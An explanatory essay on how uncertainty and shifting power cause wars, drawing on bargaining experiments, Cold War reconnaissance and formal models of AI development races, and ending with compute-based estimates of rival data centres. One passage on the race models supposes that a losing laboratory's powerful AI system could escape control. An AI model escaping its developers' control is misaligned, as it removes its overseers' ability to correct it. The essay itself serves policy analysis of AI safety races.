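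The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks states will rarely succeed in signalling limited intentions. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he argues that great powers cannot be confident of each other's intentions. Only a few people know a government's plans for using force, and they can lie. A state's political system is a poor guide because, in his view, democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Arms reductions would be better evidence, but great powers seldom make large ones because this would leave them vulnerable. Buying only defensive weapons would not prove much either. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Past behaviour helps only if the leaders, their goals and their circumstances stay the same. Even if others knew a state's present plans perfectly,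 they would not know its future ones.

Yoder argues that a state can still reassure its rivals, because signals can be partly credible. He agrees that a benign state may hesitate to disarm because doing so would expose it to other enemies, and that a rival may not know which of several aims lies behind an action. A military AI programme could be meant to protect a coastline or to control foreign trade, for example, and a hostile government would always give the less alarming reason.

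Rosato's case is strongest against signals meant to reveal what a state wants. It is much weaker against deposits and other penalties, which can work even if B never learns what A wants. He also sets a higher standard than B needs to hold back. With *r* at 20 per cent and the other numbers as before, B could think A as likely as not to turn aggressive and still prefer to wait. But Rosato expects uncertainty to lead first to arms races and only possibly to war, and doubts too weak to justify an attack may still make B race. Patell and Guest also warn that a government that fears domination may develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up.

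## Evidence from past wars and bargaining experiments

Models can show that uncertainty and commitment problems can each cause a war, but not how often they do. The historical record doesn't settle this easily. Private information rarely appears in the data sets that political scientists use to compare hundreds of disputes, though archives may reveal it decades later for a few well-studied wars. Expected shifts in power are no easier to observe. Researchers can measure how strong a state became, but the decision to attack depends on how strong its rival expected it to become. A successful preventive war also stops the state's growth, so researchers can't check whether the rival's forecast was right.

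Bargaining can also hide the effects of new weapons. Early and Gartzke (2021) point out in *Spying from Space* that researchers have found little systematic evidence linking weapons to war, partly because governments foresee what a new weapon can do. The weaker side becomes less willing to fight and the stronger side more willing, so a large change in military power may show up in diplomatic deals instead of wars.

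In laboratory experiments, researchers decide what each player knows and when power shifts, but the players are usually students who stand to lose only a few dollars.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

The political scientist Kai Quek had 70 Harvard students play national leaders dividing a prize of 10 points. Country A proposed a division, and Country B either agreed or went to war. If B agreed, A confirmed its demand in a second stage, and B could again agree or fight. Each side lost 2 points in a war. A first-stage war split the prize 5–5, which left each side with 3 points. A second-stage war split it 7–3 in A's favour, which left A with 5 and B with 1.

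Quek varied whether the computer held A to its first proposal or let A change it, and whether each player knew the other's cost of war or only its own. Combining these conditions gave four groups.

Suppose A proposed to keep 6 points and leave 4 for B. With enforcement, B could rely on getting the 4, more than the 3 it could get by fighting. Without enforcement, A could raise its demand to 8 in the second stage, and B would have to accept 2 because fighting would by then get it only 1. If B foresaw this, it would fight at once.

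The students behaved much as the theory predicts. War occurred in 59 per cent of outcomes without enforcement and 20 per cent with it. After five rounds, Quek removed enforcement from the groups that had it and introduced it in the others. Among students who knew each other's costs, removing enforcement raised the share of wars from 33 to 67 per cent between one round and the next, and introducing it lowered the share from 56 to 11 per cent. Enforcement again made war much less likely in five later rounds, when B could attack at any moment without waiting for A's demand.

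Whether the students knew each other's costs made no significant difference, but Quek's experiment can't show that private information doesn't matter. It tested uncertainty about the cost of war rather than about the chance of winning, and Fey and Ramsay's work on mediation suggests that uncertainty about costs is easier to bargain around. Every student also faced a coming shift in power, so the result is little evidence about rivals whose relative strength is stable. The 70 students made only 35 pairs, or about nine in each group, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of private information.

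A larger experiment found a weaker effect of commitment. For *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) recruited 230 participants at Nanjing Audit University for three versions of a similar game. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepted or fought for all 20. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens. In the main version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second.

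Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage and was not bound to give anything in the next, so in theory war was unavoidable. In the second version, the declining player started with a 70 per cent chance of winning, so war was worth 9 tokens and an offer of 9 or 10 was enough to prevent it. The third version kept the first version's larger shift but made the rising player's offer for the second stage binding.

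| Version of the game | Wars in the first stage, predicted | Wars in the first stage, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger shift, later offer not binding | 100% | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift, later offer not binding | 0% | 41.0% |
| Larger shift, later offer binding | 0% | 44.3% |

Both changes reduced war, but by far less than the theory predicts. Binding offers lowered the share of wars by only 12 percentage points, compared with 39 in Quek's experiment, partly because rising players often promised too little. In 42 per cent of cases they promised fewer than 11 tokens in total, and war followed 60 per cent of those offers. Even when they promised enough, 32 per cent of declining players fought. A government that could make a binding promise might likewise promise too little.

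The Nanjing students' choices did confirm the fear behind the commitment problem. When the rising player's plans for the second stage were not binding, the plans had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought. Declining players were right to ignore these plans, because in the main version, rising players who reached the second stage offered an average of less than half a token out of 10.

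In further versions, Abbink and colleagues let players exchange messages before each round, or kept the same pairs together throughout. Both changes made preventive war less common. Raising the cost of fighting from 5 tokens to 9 almost eliminated it, as long as the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage. Lowering the cost to 1 token made war more common. They also describe an earlier experiment by Tingley, in which preventive wars were more frequent when players gave more weight to the future, as Powell's model predicts.

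### Japan in 1941 and other declining states

To check whether his result was realistic, Quek studied how Japan's leaders decided to attack the United States in 1941, and concluded that the case was consistent with his experiment. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer and was building a navy that Japan could not match. A settlement would have required Japan to give up much of what it had conquered in exchange for oil, and Washington could have cut off the oil again once Japan was weaker. Japan's decision closely fits the political scientist Levy's description of preventive war as one of many strategies that follow a "better-now-than-later logic".

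But Japan's leaders also hoped that heavy early losses would persuade the Americans to compromise, and they badly misjudged American resolve. Had they known how the United States would respond, some of them might have preferred even a bad settlement. The case therefore contains both of Fearon's causes. A single case that ended in war can't show how many declining states have faced similar prospects and held back.

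Counting more cases helps only if the count includes what leaders expected. The political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 rivalries between a rising power and a ruling one and found that 12 led to war. We can't tell from this count whether the ruling power in each case foresaw its decline, or whether it fought for that reason.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts as a proxy for what leaders expected at the time. When one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it.

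Of the evidence discussed here, this is the most direct statistical support for the preventive motive, because it links the expected shift to the side that attacks. It still assumes that leaders expected roughly what the model predicted. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to collapse would appear in the data as one that feared the rival's growth. The finding also concerns only likelihood, so it doesn't imply that most declining states attack or that most wars are preventive.

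### What satellites changed

Reconnaissance satellites are a useful test of whether better information prevents war, because they suddenly let a few states see far more of their rivals. Early and Gartzke compared pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010 and found that a pair was significantly less likely to have a military dispute with high casualties if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites. The effect was especially strong if both did. The pattern remained when they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

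States with satellites are unusual in other ways. Most of the first owners also had nuclear weapons, which give an attacker a separate reason to hold back. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but they can't remove all the differences between states with satellites and states without them.

If satellites did prevent wars, they may have done so by making surprise attacks harder rather than by reducing uncertainty about the balance of power. Early and Gartzke emphasize surprise in an article for the Lowy Institute. A large invasion needs a build-up that satellites can see, and an attacker who knows the target is watching can no longer count on catching it unprepared. A state with satellites also has less need to strike first out of fear that an attack is coming.

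In Powell's model, satellites that reduced the advantage of striking first would ease a commitment problem. If war destroys 20 per cent of what is in dispute, a peaceful division is possible only if that advantage is at most 25 points. Satellites that cut it from 30 points to 20 would therefore make a peaceful division possible, even if neither state learned anything new about which of them was stronger overall.

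Early and Gartzke also think information plays a role. A traditional spy's discoveries usually have to stay secret, which makes them more useful in an attack than in negotiations. Satellites work in the open, and the target usually can't stop them, so both sides can take what the satellites reveal into account when they bargain. The effect is stronger when both states have satellites, which fits this explanation. But it also fits the explanation that satellites make surprise attacks harder, since neither side can then hide an attack. The study is stronger evidence that satellites reduced serious conflict than it is for any particular explanation of why.

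Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed the limits of this kind of information. In January, while Russian forces were gathering at the border, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that satellites could establish the "what" of international affairs but not the "why". Vladimir Putin denied only that the build-up was preparation for an invasion, which no photograph could disprove. In an article for 360info after the invasion, they noted that many observers had thought he was bluffing, although the American and British governments predicted some details of the attack so well that Russian commanders had to change their plans. Good information about Russian capabilities helped Ukraine and its supporters to resist the invasion but didn't prevent it.

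Satellites can also help an attacker find its targets, so the pictures that reassured Washington could make Soviet forces easier to hit. According to the Space Policy Institute (2024), the historian Aaron Bateman has used declassified documents to show that reconnaissance technology helped the United States adopt more flexible plans for conventional and nuclear targeting late in the Cold War.

### The missile gap

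The early Cold War shows that a government with very little information about its rival may believe the rival is preparing for war. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) recounts that some American maps of the Soviet Union dated from the time of the tsars, and that the Soviet security service caught most of the American agents sent into the country. In 1950 the CIA warned President Truman that the Soviet Union was preparing for major hostilities. Truman's private journals indicate that he seriously considered striking first. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, also urged the government to consider a first strike.

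American officials feared first a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap". In 1956 the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union already had about 100 of its new M-4 long-range bombers. U-2 spy planes then photographed all the major Soviet bomber bases, and the pictures showed no M-4s. In February 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 missiles capable of reaching the United States by 1961. After Corona, the first American photographic satellite, returned its first pictures in August 1960, the agency cut this estimate to between 10 and 25. By 1964 it was highly confident that the Soviet Union had no more than 197 such missiles, while the United States had more than 800.

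Muszyński-Sulima argues that this information ended serious discussion of a preventive strike. It probably made a strike harder to advocate, but the timing suggests that satellites were only part of the reason. Eisenhower's government had formally rejected preventive war in 1954, when it still knew very little about Soviet forces and six years before Corona's first photographs. The growing danger of Soviet retaliation was also a good reason to avoid a nuclear war, however accurate the intelligence.

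Corona's photographs reassured the Americans largely because they showed that the Soviet missile force was small. Equally accurate photographs of 200 missiles, with dozens more under construction, would have strengthened LeMay's argument. The photographs also put pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whose boasts about missiles had depended on nobody being able to count them. In October 1961 a senior American defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Historians often include this exposed weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

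During the Cuban missile crisis, clouds kept a Corona satellite from photographing Cuba, but its pictures of Eastern Europe showed that Soviet allies there had raised the readiness of their forces only slightly. President Kennedy's advisers inferred that Moscow was not preparing for a major war. Military activity was evidence of intentions here because a government planning a war in Europe would have needed to move its troops.

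Information also had to reach people who would believe it. Eisenhower knew from the U-2 flights that there was no bomber gap, but he could not reveal this without admitting that the flights had violated Soviet airspace. Muszyński-Sulima writes that members of Congress, who weren't allowed to know the source of the conclusions, questioned them and kept military budgets high.

### When learning leads to war

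If uncertainty about strength were the main cause of war, fighting should stop once both sides have learned how strong the other is. Powell argues from this that theories based on information explain long wars poorly. In Fearon's data on 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon doubts that the fighters were still mistaken about each other after so long. Wars between states tend to be much shorter. The 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. The objection to informational theories is therefore much stronger for civil wars than for wars between states.

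Powell's main example of a war that uncertainty does not explain is Britain's war with Germany. In 1938, after Germany had annexed Austria, the senior official at the British Foreign Office could still believe that Hitler's expansion might stop at the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. In March 1939 Hitler occupied most of what remained of the country, where few Germans lived. In late August the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

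However, Hitler may have been the one who was uncertain, and might have held back if he had known that Britain would fight for Poland. On 22 August 1939 he told his commanders that the West would probably not intervene. Three days later he ordered the attack on Poland, then cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready for war. As late as 31 August, the day before the invasion, the chief of the army's general staff recorded that Hitler expected that Britain and France would not strike.

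Powell accepts that uncertainty probably affected when the war began. He thinks Hitler would not have pressed Poland in the spring of 1939 if he had known that Britain would stand firm, because Hitler didn't expect German armaments to be ready for a war with the West until 1943 or later. But Powell argues that Britain and Germany would have fought eventually even with complete information. By the summer of 1940 Hitler could see that Britain would not make peace on his terms, and he still attacked it.

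That last step is weaker than the rest of the argument. By then Germany had defeated France, so Hitler's willingness to attack an isolated Britain doesn't establish that he would have chosen a war against both countries in 1939. In June 1940 he thought Britain probably needed "one more demonstration of our military might" before it gave in. He was still fighting partly to change Britain's mind, which is how information-based theories explain battles. Powell's case is stronger for Britain, which gave up hope of a settlement because it had learned more about Hitler's aims.

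Britain also faced a commitment problem. Each concession made Germany stronger for the next round of demands, and Hitler had already broken the agreement he signed at Munich.

### Misperception, leaders and domestic politics

Other scholars doubt that states calculate as these theories assume. *The Past and Future of War* attributes much of history's aggression to a desire for standing. On this account, rising powers fight to win recognition, and dominant powers such as France under Louis XIV and Napoleon start wars because hubris leads their rulers to seek even more standing. Preventive war theory, by contrast, predicts that the state that expects to decline will attack first.

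Bell and Johnson's results somewhat favour the preventive account, but fear of decline and ambition are hard to separate in individual wars. Germany in 1914 was rising relative to Britain and feared it was falling behind Russia. Japan in 1941 wanted to dominate East Asia and also expected to grow weaker relative to the United States. A historian could describe either country as an ambitious challenger or a frightened one, and both descriptions would be partly right.

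Who governs a country also seems to affect its risk of conflict. Sekeris (2010) found that between 1975 and 2001, international conflict was more likely in countries whose head of state or defence minister was a military officer. Sekeris explains this as a commitment problem. If the same person controls both the decision to arm and the decision to attack, rivals have less reason to trust that the country will do neither. Causation could also run the other way, since a country that expects a war may be more likely to put officers in charge. Powell allows that a shift of power between factions inside a country can produce a war that two unified states would have avoided.

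Misperception poses a more basic problem for these theories. Bargaining models usually assume that leaders are willing to change their minds when they get better information, and the information helps only if they are. A government that knows it is uncertain has a reason to look for evidence and to hedge, but a confidently wrong one does not, as Lake argued about the American government before the Iraq War. Hitler still expected Britain not to act even after its alliance with Poland had made him postpone his invasion.

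None of this evidence reliably shows what share of wars each cause explains. Commitment problems do seem to be more than a theoretical possibility, since they appear in controlled experiments, in Bell and Johnson's data and in the reasoning of Japanese leaders. The evidence that information helps prevent war is more mixed.

### What carries over to AI

The temptation to exploit a stronger position is the laboratory result that applies most readily to AI races. Students in Nanjing who became more powerful took nearly everything, though they had nothing against their partners and the sums were small. A government with decisive AI would have other motives, including fear of retaliation and concern for its allies, but its rivals could reasonably want more than a promise not to exploit its advantage.

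Every student in the experiments knew how far the odds would move and when, which made the shift in power much easier to foresee than it would be with AI. Doubt about an AI-driven shift may restrain rivals, but perhaps not if the possible shift is very large. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the standard model and examines pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992. It finds that less probable but more extreme shifts are more dangerous. A sceptical official might see superintelligence as a shift of this kind, improbable but extreme.

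The cost of fighting probably has a similar effect in AI races. A nuclear war resembles the high-cost Nanjing version, while a cyberattack on a data centre looks more like the version in which fighting cost 1 token.

Reconnaissance satellites are only a partly encouraging precedent for AI races. Corona could count missiles, and early Soviet missiles took about 24 hours to prepare for launch, so satellites had a chance to detect an attack in advance. An invasion or a large air strike to stop an AI project would still require visible preparations, but a cyberattack would not. Satellites would therefore not provide the protection from surprise that Early and Gartzke describe against the easiest form of attack.

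Governments would also find it difficult to make knowledge about AI as public as knowledge from satellites. A government that learns about a rival's model through a spy or a hacked network has to conceal how it knows, as Eisenhower did with the U-2. The rival may not realise how much the government knows, so the two can't easily use the information to reach a deal.

Very little of this evidence concerns companies. Laboratories can't invade each other, and none of the historical cases involves private firms that answer to the same government. The experiments are somewhat closer, because a regulator can make a company keep its promises, as Quek's computer did with the players. But even with enforcement, a fifth of the outcomes were wars. In the first three rounds, most of those wars came after A had offered B exactly what B could get by fighting, so B had no reason to prefer the deal. Similarly,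 a company has no reason to sign a safety agreement if it would gain nothing from it.

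## How knowledge of a rival's progress affects safety

A developer that learns how far a rival has progressed may neglect safety rather than attack, accepting a higher chance that its own system will cause a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. The short paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later researchers have extended it.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

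A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### A close pair and a distant pair

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5. The leader has a capability of 1.0 and the follower 0.6, and both know this. If the leader took every precaution, its score would be 0. The follower could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.6, which would be worth almost 0.6 to it, compared with 0.5 for losing. So the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.8. To win, the follower would then have to go below 0.4, which would be worth less to it than the 0.4 it gets by losing to a leader that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The leader therefore wins, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

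If the follower's capability is 0.95, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.1 to leave the follower nothing to gain by undercutting it, and the chance of disaster is then 90 per cent. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knew only its own capability, the leader could not tell these two situations apart. With two teams, each would set its safety at its own capability divided by 1 + *e*. For the leader that is 0.67, so the chance of disaster would be 33 per cent in both cases. Learning each other's capability lowers that risk to 20 per cent if the teams are far apart and raises it to 90 per cent if they are close.

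In the close pair, the leader would still win if both teams took every precaution. The outcome would then be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower, instead of the 0.1 and 0.05 they get when they race by cutting corners. As in Fearon's account of war, there is a deal that both would prefer, but each would be tempted to break it.

### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk of disaster over all possible pairs of teams. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2, there is no risk when neither knows even its own capability, because both take every precaution. The risk rises to 33 per cent when each knows only its own capability and to 42 per cent when each knows both, an effect the researchers call "the curse of too much information".

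Ignorance is safe here because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether a small cut in safety would help. The cut will rarely decide the race, but it adds to the danger every time the team would have won anyway. Ignorance protects less when teams are closer in capability, because a cut then decides the race more often. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, two completely ignorant teams would still face a 50 per cent risk.

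In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this state of ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's frontier laboratories test their own models constantly, so the useful comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that also know each other's. In the model, this extra knowledge can raise or lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1.5, for example, it lowers the risk from 33 per cent to 30 per cent.

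Each extra team makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. When capabilities are private, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than corner-cutting for winning. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

### How much a small lead is worth

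Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model for a race between two states. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

Here *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, the competitors are equally likely to win, and when it is very large, the one with the higher score nearly always wins. Decisiveness is separate from decisive strategic advantage, which is about how much the winner gains.

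This formula gives the following risks for the close and distant pairs above, again with an enmity of 0.5 and both capabilities known.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 ahead | Risk of disaster, distant pair | Risk of disaster, close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 12% | 33% |
| 20 | 88% | 34% | 79% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 20% | 90% |

When decisiveness is 2, nobody cuts corners, because doing so barely improves the chance of winning. As decisiveness rises, the close pair becomes dangerous much faster than the distant one. The distant pair is somewhat safer when luck plays no part than when decisiveness is 20, because the follower can no longer hope for a lucky win and the leader has less to fear from the follower.

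Emery-Xu and colleagues then averaged over all possible pairs and plotted the risk against decisiveness, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44. The curves for private and public capabilities cross at a decisiveness of about 6. The race is safer below that point if the states know each other's capabilities, and above it if each knows only its own. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

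The curves cross because different states create the danger in the two cases. Weak states take the largest risks when capabilities are private, since each expects its rival to be stronger. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from states that can see they are closely matched. If decisiveness falls, two closely matched states quickly become more careful, because cutting corners on safety no longer does much to put either ahead. A weak state that can't see its rival's capabilities adjusts more slowly.

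The crossing point of 6 would change with the level of enmity and how widely capabilities vary, and nobody has measured the decisiveness of a real AI race. Secrecy is not always much safer above the crossing point. With the same enmity and range of capabilities but no luck at all, the average risk is about 49 per cent whether capabilities are private or public.

### Evidence from earlier technology races

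Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War, including the missile gap. In October 1957 Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". In their account, he hoped the United States would conclude it was too far behind to compete, but the fear of being behind drove the Americans to build faster. That same month, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which everyone could observe. The United States saw that it was close behind and launched its first satellite less than four months later, after a failed attempt in December.

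They contrast these races with two calmer cases. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which everyone knew to be far behind the nuclear powers, chose not to race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, so its rivals didn't know how far it had got and did not speed up in response.

These four examples illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it, because they differ in much more than information. The superpowers already had nuclear weapons when South Africa began developing its own, so it was hardly in a close race with them. The missile case shows what can happen when a state is wrongly convinced that it is behind, which is not quite the same as being uncertain.

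The atomic bomb is their main example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work and of how long it would take to build, and the United States put enormous resources into the effort. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but he and his colleagues kept worrying until the first test.

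Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of this haste to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But they also note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A dangerous project that may have started because of fear of a rival can therefore continue after that fear is gone.

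### When the loser can also cause a disaster

The analysis so far has assumed that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This is optimistic, because laboratories run powerful models internally during the race, and the second-place company's system could also escape control. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety depend on both companies' precautions, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's.

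Both states take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions have a larger share in determining the risk of disaster. Each state's precautions slow it down as much as before but now remove only part of the danger. Suppose two states with an enmity of 0.9 do not know their capabilities and would each choose a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's precautions mattered. If both sides' precautions count equally, each chooses 0.44, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent. In simulations with public capabilities, the risk also rose steadily with the loser's share, at both moderate and high decisiveness.

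A race with many careless losers would presumably be even worse, though the model included only two states. Rules that cover only the leading laboratory would therefore miss much of the danger, and would also give that laboratory less reason to be careful.

### Where intentions enter

These models represent a rival's intentions only through enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. The first is that the states may already be enemies, as the United States and Germany were in the race for the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks to beat Britain. The second is that the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would badly damage a state's security, unlike losing a race for a slightly better tank or fighter jet.

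Enmity therefore reflects both what a rival wants now and what it would do after winning. If a laboratory could bind itself to share the benefits of its AI, its competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety. But both models assume that the two sides have the same level of enmity and know it, so neither covers the case where a developer is unsure about its rival's intentions.

A small improvement in relations does little to reduce the risk of disaster when the race is close and decisive. In the close pair with no luck, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk only from 95 to 90 per cent. The risk falls to 50 per cent when enmity is 0.1 and disappears at 0.05. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 helps the distant pair more, reducing the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

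Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be, because it is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster. Suppose a government values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −900. Compared with succeeding itself, it loses 100 if a rival succeeds and 1,000 if there is a disaster, so its enmity is only 0.1. If it thought a disaster was no worse than losing the race, its enmity would be 1. The very high risks in these models therefore apply to leaders who think losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster. Leaders who took seriously the possibility that AI could kill everyone should be much more careful, even if they disliked their rivals just as much.

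When Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled states that differ in how much they fear a disaster, the more fearful state still took more risks in response to its less fearful rival.

High enmity may also cancel the safety benefit of a large gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a follower that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier paper by the same three researchers found that a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. A very hostile rival that learns it is far behind may decide that a reckless attempt is its only chance.

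### Which case resembles the present?

The race between the leading American laboratories is close. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these models, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, top the index and were roughly tied in November 2026. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, three points below the two leaders at the time. A Google model from early September had scored only 157, so a gap of a few points can close within weeks.

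Which laboratory is ahead depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first overall but GPT-6.2 Astra ahead in robotics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that, in the previous generation of models, OpenAI was ahead overall and Anthropic was ahead in software engineering. If the first laboratory to automate AI research wins the race, an overall ranking may not show who is winning.

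Each laboratory can see from published scores that the other's released models are about as good as its own, but it cannot see what the other has yet to release. The gap with China looks larger. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched in cybersecurity the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

There is much less evidence about decisiveness. The tie for first place in October and the new leaders in November suggest that a small lead on benchmarks has not so far helped anyone extend it. But the race in the models has a finish line, and nobody knows how much a one-month lead would matter once AI could improve itself without human help. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and the early stages of research, and high near the end of a race or when a technology refines an existing one.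 Frontier laboratories do a lot of refining, which suggests higher decisiveness.

Developers' beliefs about whether a small lead will decide the race matter as much as the truth, because developers choose their precautions before they know who will win. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid progress could make a race needlessly dangerous, citing excitement about language models as an example. Progress since then has made that a poor example, but the warning still applies to claims that the first laboratory to reach some milestone will win everything. If the leading laboratories believe such claims, the race between them resembles the most dangerous case in the model, in which rivals know they are close and think a small lead will decide the outcome.

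The laboratories should not necessarily hide their progress. Secrecy cannot undo public knowledge that they are tied, and it could lead a weaker developer to think it is further behind than it is. If decisiveness rises over time, though, disclosures that calm a race early on could intensify it near the end.

### What the models leave out

Both models describe a single race in which each side chooses its level of safety once and how much each side knows is fixed from the start. Real developers interact repeatedly, so they may be able to reward restraint and punish corner-cutting. They also choose what to disclose, including whether to publish a warning about their own AI systems, and they can spy or bluff.

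A team can also know a rival's capability without knowing its precautions. In the close pair, each team knows exactly how capable the other is, but must choose its own level of safety before seeing how safely the other behaves. If each could check the other's precautions and respond to them, it might stay careful for as long as the other did.

Neither model includes a government that could set a minimum level of safety. In the close pair, an enforced rule requiring complete safety would leave the leader in first place and remove the 90 per cent risk of disaster. Both teams would gain, so they might ask for the rule if they were under the same government.

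The models also leave out the possibility that the follower attacks the leader. In them, a follower that learns it is far behind can only cut corners on safety or accept defeat, and with moderate enmity it mostly accepts defeat. In Powell's model of preventive war, the same information could lead it to attack while it still had a chance of winning. Proof that one state has a large lead in AI could therefore reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk of war. The reduction in accident risk is easier to rely on when the rivals are companies, which cannot go to war.

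## What compute reporting reveals

In the race models, outcomes depend heavily on whether developers know each other's capability, but the models don't cover how developers would find out. Compute is the easiest input to count because the most capable AI systems have needed huge numbers of expensive chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposals on tracking compute for this reason. Electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure of AI development, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to track easily.

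### What a government could report or observe

| Fact about the rival | Present capability | Future capability | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips it owns | A rough upper limit | Fair for a year or so | Very little |
| Where the chips are | Little, except whether they can easily work together | Little | A little, if the site is a military base |
| Power and cooling of its data centres | Rough, through the number of chips they can support | Fair, because construction takes about two years | Very little |
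| Compute used in a training run | Better than a chip count, but still imperfect | Some, if the model is not yet released | A little |
| What the chips are doing | Good, if the report is true | Good, if it covers work on new models | More than the other facts, but the use can change quickly |

Analysts can estimate how large a training run a site could do by multiplying its peak speed by the share of that speed it achieves in practice and by the length of the run. Epoch AI puts the peak speed of Huawei's Horinger site at 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. If the site achieved 40 per cent of this, it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 18 days and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in three months. American rules have used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a threshold. An outsider who knows the site's capacity therefore knows roughly the largest model it could have trained, but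 not whether its chips were used in those months to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

A data centre is a more visible investment than the secret programmes in Debs and Monteiro's model. But even a truthful report of a training run would reveal little about what the resulting AI system is for.

### How outsiders measured Horinger

Cottier and Bye estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's Horinger data centre had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

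They began with satellite images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they concluded that it probably didn't house powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts estimate power from such equipment. The analysts compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to find how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can draw.

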